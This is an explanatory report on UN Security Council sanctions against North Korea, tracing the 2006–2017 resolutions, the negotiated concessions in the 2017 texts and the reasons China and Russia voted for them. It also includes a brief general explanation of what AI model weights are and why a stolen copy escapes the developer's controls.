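# Security Council unity on North Korea from the 2017 sanctions to the 2022 veto, and whether a theft of AI models could restore it

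## How does the Security Council impose sanctions, and what had it done to North Korea before 2017?

The United Nations Security Council has kept North Korea under sanctions since October 2006 because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. In 2017 the Council imposed heavy new sanctions three times, each by a vote of 15 to 0. In May 2022 the United States proposed further sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution, which either could have done alone. The German broadcaster DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) reported that this was the Council's first split over punishing North Korea since the sanctions began.

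### How the Council decides

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, a resolution on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting no, although the Charter's wording, read literally, would let an abstention block it too. The UN's *Voting System* page explains that a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it may abstain, and the resolution still passes if it has nine votes. The 2017 resolutions passed 15 to 0, so China and Russia voted for them when they could have let them through by abstaining.

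The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then choose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations, transport, communications and diplomatic ties. If it thinks these inadequate, it may use force under Article 42. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a ban on buying North Korean coal binds even states that were not on the Council when it voted. In *Resolution 2375* (2017), the Council followed its usual formula, finding "a clear threat to international peace and security" and then acting under Chapter VII and "taking measures under its Article 41". The mention of Article 41 matters to governments that fear a war in Korea, because it makes the resolution hard to read as permission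 for one.

States must comply when the Security Council "decides" something in a resolution, but when it "calls upon" them to act, it is only urging them. Su and Saalman (2017), in *China's Engagement of North Korea*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give an example from November 2016. The Council called upon states to reduce the staff of North Korean embassies but did not require them to, and China, which puts great weight on diplomatic contact, had no interest in closing embassies.

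The Council can also issue presidential statements and press statements, neither of which imposes sanctions. Its president reads the first kind aloud at a formal public meeting and the second to journalists. The *Glossary* of the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) ranks presidential statements below resolutions and press statements below both. The usual procedure for both kinds of statement is consensus, according to a UN table of Council actions, so any of the fifteen members, including the elected ones, can block one. Members who cannot agree on a formal text often settle for a press statement, according to *In Hindsight* (2012) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

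North Korea has drawn every level of response, from sanctions to statements by a few governments. On 29 August 2017 the Council issued a presidential statement condemning a missile launch over Japan. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for DPRK (North Korea)* lists that statement among its main texts. Two weeks later, after a nuclear test, the Council imposed sanctions. In March 2020 members discussed another missile test, and five European governments then read out a joint statement, which committed only those governments. The chronology in Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* records both the discussion and the joint statement.

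The Security Council member that writes the first draft of a resolution is called the penholder. On North Korea this is the United States, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). No rule assigns the role. SCProcedure's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026) describes penholders as mostly self-appointed, and other members sometimes draft too. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the penholders on most issues, which they justify chiefly by their institutional memory and capacity (Security Council Report, 2026). As penholder, the United States chooses what to propose and has a large say in when to propose it. The role gives it no power to pass anything, so the real negotiation over North Korea has been between the United States and China.

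### The resolutions of 2006 to 2016

The Council passed a resolution about North Korea's nuclear activities in 1993, but it first imposed sanctions in resolution 1718, passed five days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea conducted four more tests by the end of 2016, and each led to another resolution. The table draws on the American analyst Wuthnow's list in *A View from the United States on Sino-U.S. Relations* and on Su and Saalman's count of the days between test and vote.

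| Resolution | Adopted | Trigger | Days from test to vote | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | 14 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 5 | Ban on selling North Korea major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries; optional cargo inspections |
| 1874 | 12 June 2009 | Second nuclear test | 18 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; limits on financial services; Panel of Experts |
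| 2094 | 7 March 2013 | Third nuclear test | 23 | Ban on new North Korean bank branches abroad; clearer list of luxury goods |
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a missile launch | 56 | Compulsory cargo inspections; ban on coal and mineral exports, with exceptions; ban on jet fuel sales |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | 82 | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc; suspension of scientific exchanges |

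One more resolution belongs to the series: 2087, of January 2013, which answered a rocket launch and not a nuclear test.

The Council adopted all of these resolutions unanimously, beginning with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1718* (2006) and continuing for ten years. The votes were unanimous mostly because the United States settled its texts with China before bringing them to a vote. Where China would not agree, there was generally nothing to vote on, so a list of adopted resolutions leaves those cases out. In 2010, for example, North Korea sank a South Korean warship, the Cheonan, and later shelled Yeonpyeong Island. Wuthnow recounts that China blocked any substantive UN action on either attack.

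In the bargaining over the 2006 sanctions, China refused a general arms embargo and kept an exemption for light weapons. In 2009 it successfully lobbied to make cargo inspections voluntary, and they remained so until 2016. American officials also warned Beijing in 2009 that a weak response from the Council would increase support in Washington for a pre-emptive attack. Jeffrey Bader, one of the officials who delivered the warning, thought it helped win China's support for resolution 1874.

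After the test of January 2016, two months of talks, including conversations between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, led to the first ban on North Korean coal and iron. China had insisted on an exemption for sales that served people's "livelihood purposes", a phrase nobody defined. Su and Saalman point out that this made it hard to tell lawful shipments from unlawful ones, and that much depended on what the buying state chose to report. Nine months after the ban, Resolution 2321 partly fixed the problem by capping North Korea's coal sales at about $401 million a year, or 7.5 million tonnes, though it kept the exemption for iron ore. Wuthnow estimates that the cap amounted to a cut of about 60 per cent in China's purchases of North Korean coal.

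According to Su and Saalman, China's attitude changed with North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013. After the votes of 2006 and 2009, China's ambassador had stressed that the Council should suspend or lift the sanctions once North Korea complied. From 2013 on, China's ambassador no longer said this. In September 2013, China published a 238-page list of goods with both civilian and military uses that its firms could not export to North Korea.

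Yet the gap between test and resolution kept growing, from 5 days to 82. Su and Saalman suggest that China had become more cautious about where the resolutions were leading, and that it resented a planned American missile defence system in South Korea. Another, simpler reason is that there was more to argue about. A ban on luxury goods costs China little, but a cap on coal affects Chinese importers and the finances of a neighbour that China does not want to see collapse.

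Under the sanctions in force at the end of 2016, North Korea could still export seafood and textiles and send workers abroad for wages, and other states could sell it unlimited crude oil. The 2017 resolutions restricted all of these in under five months, and the Council adopted the September round nine days after the test that prompted it. Another unanimous vote would not have been surprising, but the severity and speed of the 2017 measures need explaining.

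### The committee and the investigators

Resolution 1718 also set up a committee to run the sanctions, known as the 1718 Committee. All fifteen Council members sit on it, and it decides by consensus, according to the UN page on its work. The committee adds people and organisations to the sanctions list, and states must then freeze their assets and refuse entry to the listed people. It also rules on exemption requests, considers alleged violations and reports to the Council every 90 days. By September 2018, the list held 80 people and 75 organisations.

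The committee does much of this in writing. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2018) describes a "no-objection procedure", under which a proposal normally takes effect if no member objects within five working days. A member not ready to agree can place a hold on it, usually for up to six months, and may ask for three more months in extraordinary circumstances. In effect, all fifteen members have the blocking power in the committee that only five have in the Council, and they can use it there without a public vote.

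An elected member customarily chairs the committee. In August 2026 it had no chair, because the Council had not agreed on that year's committee posts. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026), in The National, links the failure to a dispute over who should lead the committee on Iran.

The Council added a Panel of Experts in 2009 through resolution 1874. A UN official told the Council in May 2025 that the Panel gathered information from governments and UN bodies, reported twice a year on how states were carrying out the sanctions and who was breaking them, and made recommendations (UN Security Council, meeting record *S/PV.9912*, 2025). The Panel could publish its findings, but only the committee or the Council could add names to the sanctions list. In 2018 it had eight members, who specialised in fields such as finance, missile technology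 and shipping. Five came from the Council's permanent members, including China and Russia, whose firms the Panel's work could embarrass, and the others came from Japan, South Korea and South Africa.

The sanctions have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States or any other permanent member could veto. But the Panel's mandate ran for about a year at a time and lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so a single veto could end its monitoring while the sanctions stayed in force. Russia cast that veto in March 2024, as Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea) Sanctions Fact Sheet* records.

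The Council also relies on governments to enforce the sanctions and report back. By August 2018, only 110 of the 193 UN members had reported on how they were applying resolution 2270, and 101 had done so for resolution 2321.

### Why China's vote counts for most

In 2014 China bought 89 per cent of North Korea's exports and supplied 87 per cent of its imports, according to Wuthnow. These figures exclude the Kaesong industrial complex, a zone in North Korea where the two Koreas did business. South Korea closed Kaesong in February 2016, which left the North even more dependent on China. China had also been the only major foreign supplier of food aid since 2009.

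Because North Korea's trade is so concentrated, an export ban can take away nearly all of its sales if China applies it, but roughly a tenth at most if China does not. This is why American negotiators spent months negotiating with Beijing when they already had nine votes within reach, and why they preferred a weaker text that China would support to a stronger one on which it would abstain. Russia's veto has the same legal force as China's, but in the years before 2017 Russia had far less trade to withhold.

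A Chinese vote for sanctions in the Security Council does not guarantee that they are enforced at the border with North Korea. Traders in north-eastern China told Su and Saalman that the 2013 resolution had made no significant difference to their business. Local governments there wanted growth and kept planning industrial parks and tourism with North Korea after the 2016 tests. One small lender, the Hunchun Rural Commercial Bank, opened an international division at the end of 2013 specialising in Russia and North Korea. By June 2015 it had handled 114 cash transactions with North Korea worth about $102 million.

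The large banks behaved differently. The Bank of China closed the account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in May 2013. Some Chinese experts attribute this more to fear of American secondary sanctions than to the Council's resolution. Secondary sanctions are penalties that Washington puts on foreign firms and banks that deal with a sanctioned state. If these experts are right, some of China's apparent compliance with the UN was a response to American pressure.

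### What model weights are

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer produces them by running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers until it performs well. For a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, this takes a great deal of money, computing hardware and skill, but copying the finished file takes none of these. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and the owner may not notice the theft because it still has the original. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can turn away North Korean customers, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. A successful break-in would be a cheap way for a government to get a model that it cannot buy openly and could hardly afford to build.

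## What did the three sanctions resolutions of 2017 do, and what was taken out to get them passed?

Between August and December 2017 the Security Council passed three resolutions that banned or limited the trade that earlier sanctions had left open to North Korea. The table continues the earlier one, with paragraph numbers in brackets. Dates are in New York time, as in the resolutions; three of the four tests took place on the following day in Korean time.

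| Resolution | Adopted | Trigger | Days from test to vote | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | ICBM launches on 3 and 28 July | 33 and 8 | Bans on exports of coal, iron and iron ore (8), seafood (9) and lead; no increase in workers abroad (11); no new joint ventures (12) |
| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, 2 September | 9 | Ship inspections by consent (7–8); ban on sales of natural gas liquids to North Korea (13); cap on refined oil (14); freeze on crude (15); ban on textile exports (16); no new work permits (17); closure of joint ventures (18) |
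| 2397 | 22 December 2017 | Launch of the Hwasong-15 ICBM, 28 November | 24 | Caps of 4 million barrels of crude (4) and 500,000 of refined oil (5); bans on most remaining exports (6) and on sales of machinery, vehicles and metals to North Korea (7); workers sent home within 24 months (8); seizure of ships in port (9); trigger clause on oil (28) |

### August: coal, iron, lead and seafood

The United States wrote resolution 2371 after several weeks of talks with China alone. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Resolution Vote* (2017), the other thirteen members received the text on 4 August, the day before the vote. Russia and some others complained that they had no time to study it or consult their capitals, but they voted for it.

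The resolution replaced the cap on coal exports and the livelihood exemption for iron with outright bans. A legal note, *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, 2375* (2017), describes coal as North Korea's largest source of external revenue. The Council also banned exports of lead, lead ore and seafood. It capped the number of North Koreans working abroad at the existing level, though the 1718 Committee could approve more for purposes such as humanitarian aid. Firms could keep their existing joint ventures with North Korean partners but could not start new ones.

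On the day of the vote, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, told the Council that North Korea would lose a third of its exports and hard currency. Her French colleague, François Delattre, put the loss at probably more than $1 billion a year (UN Security Council, *8019th meeting*, 2017). The two figures roughly agree. The United States later valued goods that made up nearly 10 per cent of North Korea's 2016 exports at $264 million, which implies total exports of about $2.7 billion, a third of which is $900 million. Both ambassadors were describing what North Korea would lose if every state obeyed the resolution.

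The United States settled the August text with China before anyone else saw it, so less is public about what it gave up then than about its later concessions. The resolution did not restrict oil. American officials had previously suggested an oil embargo, but China, which supplies most of North Korea's crude, had resisted. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, regretted that a paragraph Russia had proposed found no support. He did not describe the paragraph, but he immediately warned against "military misadventures", so it probably concerned the use of force. He credited Russian insistence for the resolution's humanitarian exemptions. He also said that sanctions pressure on North Korea was now exhausted, but Russia voted for more sanctions five weeks later.

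### September: what the United States asked for and what it got

After the nuclear test, Haley announced on 4 September that she wanted a vote a week later. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017), a preview of the September vote, her mission sent a draft to all fifteen members on 6 September, instead of settling it with China first as usual. This made both the opening US demands and the later concessions visible. Experts from the fifteen missions met on 8 September, and ambassadors bargained over the weekend. Late on Sunday the 10th, the United States put a much softer text "in blue", meaning it was ready for a vote. Talks with China and Russia went on into Monday, the day of the vote.

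Readers can follow the bargaining by comparing the American draft of 6 September (*Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017)), the weekend text that a blog posted on 11 September (*Blue draft resolution on North Korea sanctions* (2017)), and the adopted resolution.

| Subject | American draft, 6 September | Adopted text, 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Complete ban | No state may supply more than it did in the previous 12 months |
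| Refined oil | Complete ban | 500,000 barrels for October to December 2017, then 2 million a year |
| Natural gas liquids | Complete ban | Complete ban |
| Textiles | Complete ban | Ban, with 90 days to deliver under existing contracts |
| Ships on the high seas | States may board certain ships by force | States should inspect suspect ships if the flag state consents |
| Workers abroad | No new permits; expulsion of workers who send money to the government | No new permits; existing contracts may run their course |
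| Kim Jong Un | Asset freeze and travel ban | Not listed |
| North Korean government and ruling party | Freeze on all assets abroad | Left out |
| Joint ventures | Closure within 90 days unless the committee approves | Closure within 120 days unless the committee approves, with exemptions for Chinese and Russian projects |

The largest demand the United States dropped was an oil embargo. China would not accept one, so the United States settled for freezing crude oil supplies at their existing level and capping refined products.

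The power to board ships would have been the most dangerous to use. The draft authorised "all necessary measures", the Council's standard phrase for permitting force, but only against ships that the committee had selected for inspection or that were already under an asset freeze. Several members still worried about boarding a ship without the consent of its flag state, the country where it is registered. The draft also invoked Chapter VII without the usual mention of Article 41. The weekend text restored that mention and removed the authorisation to use force.

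Under the adopted text, a flag state that refuses an inspection at sea must send the ship to a port to be inspected. If it does neither, the committee "shall consider" freezing the ship. The flag state must then strike the ship from its register, but only after the committee has listed it, a condition the negotiators added on the last day. Any one member of the committee can block the listing.

Removing Kim Jong Un's name from the sanctions list probably made little practical difference. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Kim was unlikely to have accounts or property abroad to seize. But paragraph 15 of the draft would have frozen all foreign assets of the North Korean government and the ruling Workers' Party, and forbidden anyone to make funds available to them, with exceptions for embassies and for humanitarian or similar purposes that the committee approved. The state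 controls most of North Korea's foreign trade, so a ban on paying the government would have outlawed much of the trade that the other paragraphs still allowed. It might have done almost as much damage as the oil embargo.

The annexes were also cut. The draft listed five people for sanctions, including Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, but the resolution listed only Pak Yong Sik, a member of the party's military commission. The resolution kept three of the draft's seven organisations: the military commission, the party department that controls senior appointments and the propaganda department. It dropped the national airline, the army, the defence ministry and the State Affairs Commission. The draft had also named nine ships and 42 types of equipment. The Council instead gave the committee 15 days to agree on those lists, and promised to complete them itself within another seven days if the committee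 failed.

Bargaining over North Korean workers abroad continued to the end. China and Russia hosted large numbers of them and were particularly reluctant to accept a total ban. The weekend draft let existing contracts continue, provided that each host state told the committee by 15 December how many workers it had and when their contracts would expire. The adopted text still let the contracts continue but dropped the reporting requirement.

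China and Russia also gained some political language. The American draft already repeated the Council's standard support for the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States that produced a joint statement on denuclearisation in 2005. The adopted text adds a paragraph urging "further work to reduce tensions" and another calling for denuclearisation "in a peaceful manner", but neither obliges anyone to open talks. The American official told the Los Angeles Times "It's a negotiation" when asked about the weaker text.

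### How much the September measures could hurt

Haley told the Council that the new resolution and the earlier ones together banned 90 per cent of North Korea's exports. Japan's ambassador expected the textile ban alone to cost North Korea $800 million, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). The American official put the previous year's textile exports at $726 million.

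The analyst DeThomas doubted that the loss would be nearly that large. In *UNSCR 2375*, an assessment for the North Korea website 38 North, he pointed out that Chinese manufacturers sent cloth, zips, buttons and machinery to North Korea, where low-paid workers made garments that went back to China. North Korea kept the wages and the payments to the workers' employers. The rest of the recorded export value was the cost of Chinese materials, so a good part of the income that the Council said it was taking away had never stayed in the country. DeThomas did not estimate the net figure, but his point matters for the American totals because textiles made up more than a quarter of North Korea's declared export earnings.

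He was equally sceptical about the other measures:

- Ship inspections: the United States already believed that it could board a suspect ship with the flag state's permission, so the resolution gave it no new authority.
- Workers: a ban on foreign labour is hard to enforce even for countries with honest and competent immigration services. Employers might bribe inspectors and hide the workers, who would then be open to worse abuse.
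- Crude oil: suppliers did not have to report their shipments, which left the freeze "on the honor system".

DeThomas gave the resolution some credit. He thought closer scrutiny might drive reputable firms out of joint ventures, especially if the United States threatened Chinese investors with secondary sanctions. He also valued the duty to report sales of refined oil, since nobody outside North Korea knew how much it was buying, and he saw the oil caps as a starting point for tighter limits later. The American tactics puzzled him. Washington had proposed a draft that China would have had to veto, perhaps to justify secondary sanctions, and had then given up most of it within days. He could not tell whether China had promised something in private.

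His criticisms of the text have held up better than the official estimates. In December the Council addressed two of the weaknesses he had identified. It set a numerical limit on crude oil supplies and required states to report them, and it set a deadline for sending North Korean workers abroad back home.

### December: machinery, workers and ships

When the Council met the day after the Hwasong-15 launch, its members did not seem to think more sanctions should be the immediate response. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017), a preview of the December vote, the United States then returned to its older method, negotiating with China for about a week before circulating a text on the morning of 21 December. The Council voted the following afternoon.

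The new export bans covered farm produce, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, wood and ships. The US Mission to the UN's *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) valued these goods at $264 million for 2016. The resolution also clarified that the ban on seafood extended to selling fishing rights.

The import bans covered more trade by value. Other states could no longer sell North Korea industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel or other metals. These goods had made up about 30 per cent of its imports in 2016 and were worth nearly $1.2 billion. The paragraph of the resolution that imposed the bans exempted only spare parts needed to keep North Korea's civilian airliners safe. Since China supplied most of North Korea's imports, Chinese exporters stood to lose most of those sales.

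The Council also tightened the rules on smuggling by sea. States now had to seize ships in their ports if they had reasonable grounds to believe the ships had carried banned goods, and were allowed to do the same in their territorial waters. The United States did not revive its proposal for boarding ships on the high seas. Security Council Report thought this helped members accept the rest.

The draft of 21 December 2017 gave host states 12 months to send North Korean workers home, a compromise that was already longer than the United States had first proposed. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), adopted the next day, doubled the deadline to 24 months, until 22 December 2019. The delay most benefited China and Russia, which by US estimates hosted about 50,000 and 30,000 of the nearly 100,000 North Koreans working abroad. The United States also estimated that the North Korean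 government took more than $500 million a year from these workers' wages.

States also had to report their progress after 15 months and, if they had sent home fewer than half of the workers in the first year, explain why. They did not have to return workers who were also their own citizens or whom refugee or human rights law protected.

The United States also wanted to put higher-ranking officials on the sanctions list, and China objected. The draft of 21 December named 19 people, mostly representatives of North Korean banks abroad. The adopted resolution names 16, though these include two senior men from the party department that oversees the weapons industry. The December draft also listed the defence ministry, which the United States had removed from its September list, and the adopted resolution kept it.

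### The Russian port and the Chinese dams

All three resolutions allowed Russian coal to pass through Rajin, a port in north-eastern North Korea with a railway to Khasan, just across the Russian border. Resolution 2371 exempted coal that had provably come from outside North Korea and was only passing through Rajin on its way to other countries. The American draft of 6 September would have abolished the exemption, but the weekend text kept it.

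That was not quite enough for Russia, because the new resolution also ordered states to close their joint ventures with North Korea, and the port and railway were a joint project. The weekend draft exempted only "existing China-DPRK hydroelectric power infrastructure projects". The adopted text also exempts the Rajin-Khasan project, but solely for exporting Russian coal. The timing suggests Russia obtained this on the last day of the talks. In December the Council repeated and broadened the exemption, so that nothing in resolution 2397 applies to the shipment of Russian coal through Rajin to other countries.

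These exemptions did little to reduce the pressure on North Korea. It does not own the coal and could earn only from moving and loading it, and the hydropower clause covers only existing projects. The exemptions did allow China and Russia to vote for sanctions without closing ventures of their own. Russia's exemption proved more complete than China's. The December resolution does not mention the hydropower projects, so its ban on selling machinery to North Korea appears to cover equipment for them, unless the committee grants an exception.

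### From 4.5 million barrels to 500,000

American officials announced in December that the Council had cut North Korea's imports of petrol, diesel and other refined products by 89 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure rests on an estimate and excludes crude oil. The estimate was that before the caps North Korea imported about 8.5 million barrels of oil a year, of which 4.5 million were refined products and 4 million were crude.

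| Millions of barrels a year | Refined | Crude | Total | Cut in refined | Cut in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the caps (American estimate) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | – | – |
| American draft, 6 September | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Resolution 2375 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 56% | 29% |
| Resolution 2397 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 89% | 47% |

The September row agrees with the American fact sheet quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Impact of UNSC Resolution 2375 on DPRK Oil Imports*, which gave a cut of "over 55%" in refined products and about 30 per cent in all oil. Haley told the Council that fuel would be reduced by almost 50 per cent, a little less than in her own mission's figures. In December the Council lowered the refined cap by three quarters, from 2 million barrels to 500,000. The September cap had let North Korea buy 44 per cent of the refined products it had bought before, and the December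 cap reduced that to 11 per cent, a total cut of 89 per cent.

The annual cap of 2 million barrels never took effect. Ten days before it was due to begin on 1 January 2018, the Council replaced it with a cap of 500,000 barrels a year, the same amount it had allowed for the last three months of 2017. When reported sales reach 95 per cent of the cap, or 475,000 barrels, the committee's secretary must tell all states to stop selling until the next year. Sellers must also report their sales every 30 days and make sure that the fuel serves only "livelihood purposes", a term the Council again left undefined.

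The size of the cuts depends on an uncertain estimate of how much oil North Korea had been importing. BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017) noted that the country's oil imports were hard to determine because there was so little consistent trade data, and DeThomas found that American and International Energy Agency figures differed by more than 20 per cent. If North Korea had really imported 3.6 million barrels of refined oil, a fifth less than the United States thought, the September cut would have been 44 per cent instead of 56. The December cut would still have been 86 per cent, because the cap was so low.

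The United States wanted to lower the limit on crude oil in December but gave way to China, so the Council capped supply at its estimated current level of 4 million barrels, or 525,000 tons, every 12 months. This was stricter than the September freeze because it set one total for all suppliers, instead of limiting each state to its own past sales, and required suppliers to report every 90 days. North Korea can refine crude into some of the fuel that it may no longer import. With crude included, the Council had cut the country's permitted oil by a little under half, compared with 89 per cent for refined products alone.

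### The trigger clause

The Council also committed itself to further limits on oil if North Korea tested again. The September resolution had ended with the customary statement that the Council was determined to take "further significant measures" if North Korea conducted another nuclear test or launch. Paragraph 28 of resolution 2397 repeats this and adds that the Council "decides" that it "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea tests a nuclear device or launches an ICBM.

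The wording is stronger than before because the Council uses "decides", the verb of a binding decision, where previously it had only expressed determination, and because it names oil, the supply China had worked hardest to protect. The triggering events are also broadly defined, and include the launch of any ballistic missile system that contributes to developing one of intercontinental range. A test of a shorter-range missile could therefore count if it served that purpose, though the clause does not specify who judges whether it did.

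Paragraph 28 also leaves open nearly everything about the response. It sets no figure for the reduction and no deadline, and "petroleum" could mean crude, refined products or both. A cut of a few thousand barrels would comply. The Council could have set a deadline, as it did in September when it gave itself seven days to complete the equipment and ship lists if the committee failed to agree. It could also have written a lower cap that would take effect automatically after the next launch, but under paragraph 28 nothing changes until the Council adopts another resolution.

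The promise's main weakness is that it binds the Council as a body but provides no way to make it act. A state that sells North Korea too much oil breaks an obligation the Council imposed on it, whereas a permanent member can still veto a further cut, even if doing so may go back on what it agreed to in 2017. That member could also cite the first half of the same paragraph, where the Council says it is ready to "strengthen, modify, suspend or lift" the sanctions in light of North Korea's compliance. The American fact sheet described the clause both as committing the Council to further reductions and as "a strong new political signal", and the second description is more accurate.

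## Why did China and Russia vote for the 2017 sanctions?

China and Russia voted for all three resolutions while criticising the American policy behind them. Neither government has published its internal discussions, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from diplomats' public statements, scholars' interviews with officials, and the order of events.

Five explanations are common. China and Russia may have feared that the United States would otherwise go to war in Korea. China may have feared a trade conflict with the United States and American sanctions on its banks. Both countries may have objected to North Korea's tests. They may have wanted to shape the sanctions so that the regime could survive them. Russia may also have followed China because it lost little from the sanctions. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but some of the American threats came too late to explain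 some of the votes.

### What the two ambassadors said

When the Council adopted resolution 2371 on 5 August, China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said that North Korea's launches violated Council resolutions and defied the international community. He spent much of the rest of his speech on the United States. According to the UN Security Council record, he noted that the United States had recently repeated that it did not seek regime change in North Korea, did not seek the regime's collapse, was in no hurry to reunify the peninsula, and would not send troops north of the 38th parallel, near the border between the Koreas. Liu called these assurances the "four no's" and hoped the United States would turn them into "concrete policies". Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, hoped that the US secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, had been sincere in giving such assurances.

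Both ambassadors also criticized THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), a missile defense system that the United States was installing in South Korea. China objected mainly to the radar. Reuters' *China Is Backing More UN Sanctions Against North Korea* (2017) explained that Beijing believed the radar could see deep into Chinese territory. Elizabeth Wishnick, a political scientist who contributed to Choo, Kim and colleagues' *The China-Russia Entente and the Korean Peninsula* (2019), connects this concern to China's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. China took the matter seriously enough to impose economic penalties on South Korea, one of its largest trading partners.

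Liu and Nebenzia proposed the joint road map that the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries had published on 4 July. Its first step was "suspension for suspension", which China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had proposed in March. North Korea would suspend its nuclear and missile tests, and the United States and South Korea would suspend their large military exercises. Negotiations would then deal with denuclearisation and a peace settlement in parallel, which fitted a step-by-step plan Russian diplomats had long promoted.

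The United States would not agree to this. Nikki Haley, its ambassador, told the same meeting that the exercises were defensive, had taken place openly for nearly 40 years and would continue. The United States had made two similar deals under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, and DW's *Why China won't help US against North Korea* (2017) reported that both fell through after North Korea failed to honour them. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Wishnick cites, said the exchange would also be unequal, because anyone can see whether an army has cancelled an exercise, while North Korea could continue much of its weapons work in secret and easily restart the rest.

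Nebenzia also said that states must not use sanctions for the "economic asphyxiation" of North Korea. He objected to a reference to resolution 1540, which concerns the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups, because North Korea was not supplying such groups. He still called its weapons programmes "unacceptable" and complained that it endangered ships and aircraft by launching missiles without warning.

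### What happened before each vote

China and Russia had already voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea under Donald Trump's two predecessors. In June 2017 they also supported resolution 2356, a minor measure that added names to the sanctions list. A threat Trump made in the summer of 2017 is therefore not needed to explain why they voted yes at all, but it might explain why they accepted so much more than before, and so much faster. The Council took 82 days to cap North Korea's coal exports after the nuclear test of September 2016, but little more than a week to restrict oil and ban textiles after the test a year later.

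The table shows which votes each event could have influenced.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Votes it could have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | The US Treasury proposes cutting the Bank of Dandong, a small bank in a Chinese border city, off from the American financial system | All three |
| 3 and 28 July | North Korea launches its first ICBMs | All three |
| **5 August** | **The Council adopts resolution 2371** | |
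| 8 August | Trump threatens North Korea with "fire and fury" | September, December |
| Later in August | The United States penalises more Chinese firms and individuals | September, December |
| 3 September (Korean time) | North Korea conducts its sixth nuclear test | September, December |
| By 7 September | Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin says he has an order ready against countries that trade with North Korea | September, December |
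| **11 September** | **The Council adopts resolution 2375** | |
| 12 September | Mnuchin threatens China with exclusion from the dollar system if it does not apply the sanctions | December |
| 21 September | Trump announces an order that lets the Treasury penalise foreign banks for handling trade with North Korea | December |
| 28 November | North Korea launches the Hwasong-15 ICBM | December |
| **22 December** | **The Council adopts resolution 2397** | |

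### The danger of war

A war in Korea would have harmed China far more than any of the three resolutions. Oriana Skylar Mastro interviewed Chinese officials, officers and scholars for a brief published by the United States Institute of Peace in September 2017. They worried about refugees and armed North Korean soldiers crossing the border, and about radioactive pollution if North Korea's nuclear sites were bombed or the regime sabotaged them. They also feared that the war would end with a unified Korea under American dominance. China's army had plans to move at least 100 kilometres into North Korea to secure nuclear weapons and material. Sanctions offered a way to avoid such a war, because they gave Washington an alternative to attacking and kept the crisis in the Council, where China has a veto.

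Haley later said that she had used this fear deliberately. Shortly before she resigned in October 2018, she spoke at a closed meeting of the Council for National Policy, a group of conservative activists. *Nikki Haley at the Council for National Policy*, an account in Harper's by a journalist who attended, reports her saying that she raised the possibility of an American invasion of North Korea with the Chinese ambassador after the nuclear test of September 2017. "My boss is kind of unpredictable, and I don't know what he'll do," she recalled telling him. She was blunter with the Russians, telling them, "Either you're with North Korea, or you're with the United States of America."

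This is one participant's account, given a year later to an admiring audience, and there is no published transcript. The Harper's article also gets the vote wrong, describing Haley as needing abstentions from China and Russia when both voted in favour. There is no strong reason to doubt that she said something like this to the two ambassadors, since Trump was making similar threats in public. But her story is much weaker evidence that the warning changed China's vote, because Wang Yi had publicly accepted by 7 September that the Council should do more, and the United States still had to give up most of its first draft.

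*Bringing China to Punish Nuclear Proliferators* (Hong 2019), an essay for an Israeli security journal, makes the most general case that the danger of war mattered. It compares China's behaviour towards North Korea and Iran and concludes that China puts pressure on such states mainly when war looms or its own economy is under threat. China usually combines pressure with protection, allowing trade that sanctions do not cover and overlooking some that they ban. American threats upset that balance in 2017. Hong notes that Chinese pressure on North Korea was greatest after that summer's confrontation, when North Korea threatened to surround the American island of Guam with fire. In March 2018 China's imports from North Korea were worth $12 million, 89 per cent less than a year earlier, and its exports $143 million, 56 per cent less. China relaxed its enforcement once Trump and Kim Jong Un began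 negotiating and the danger receded.

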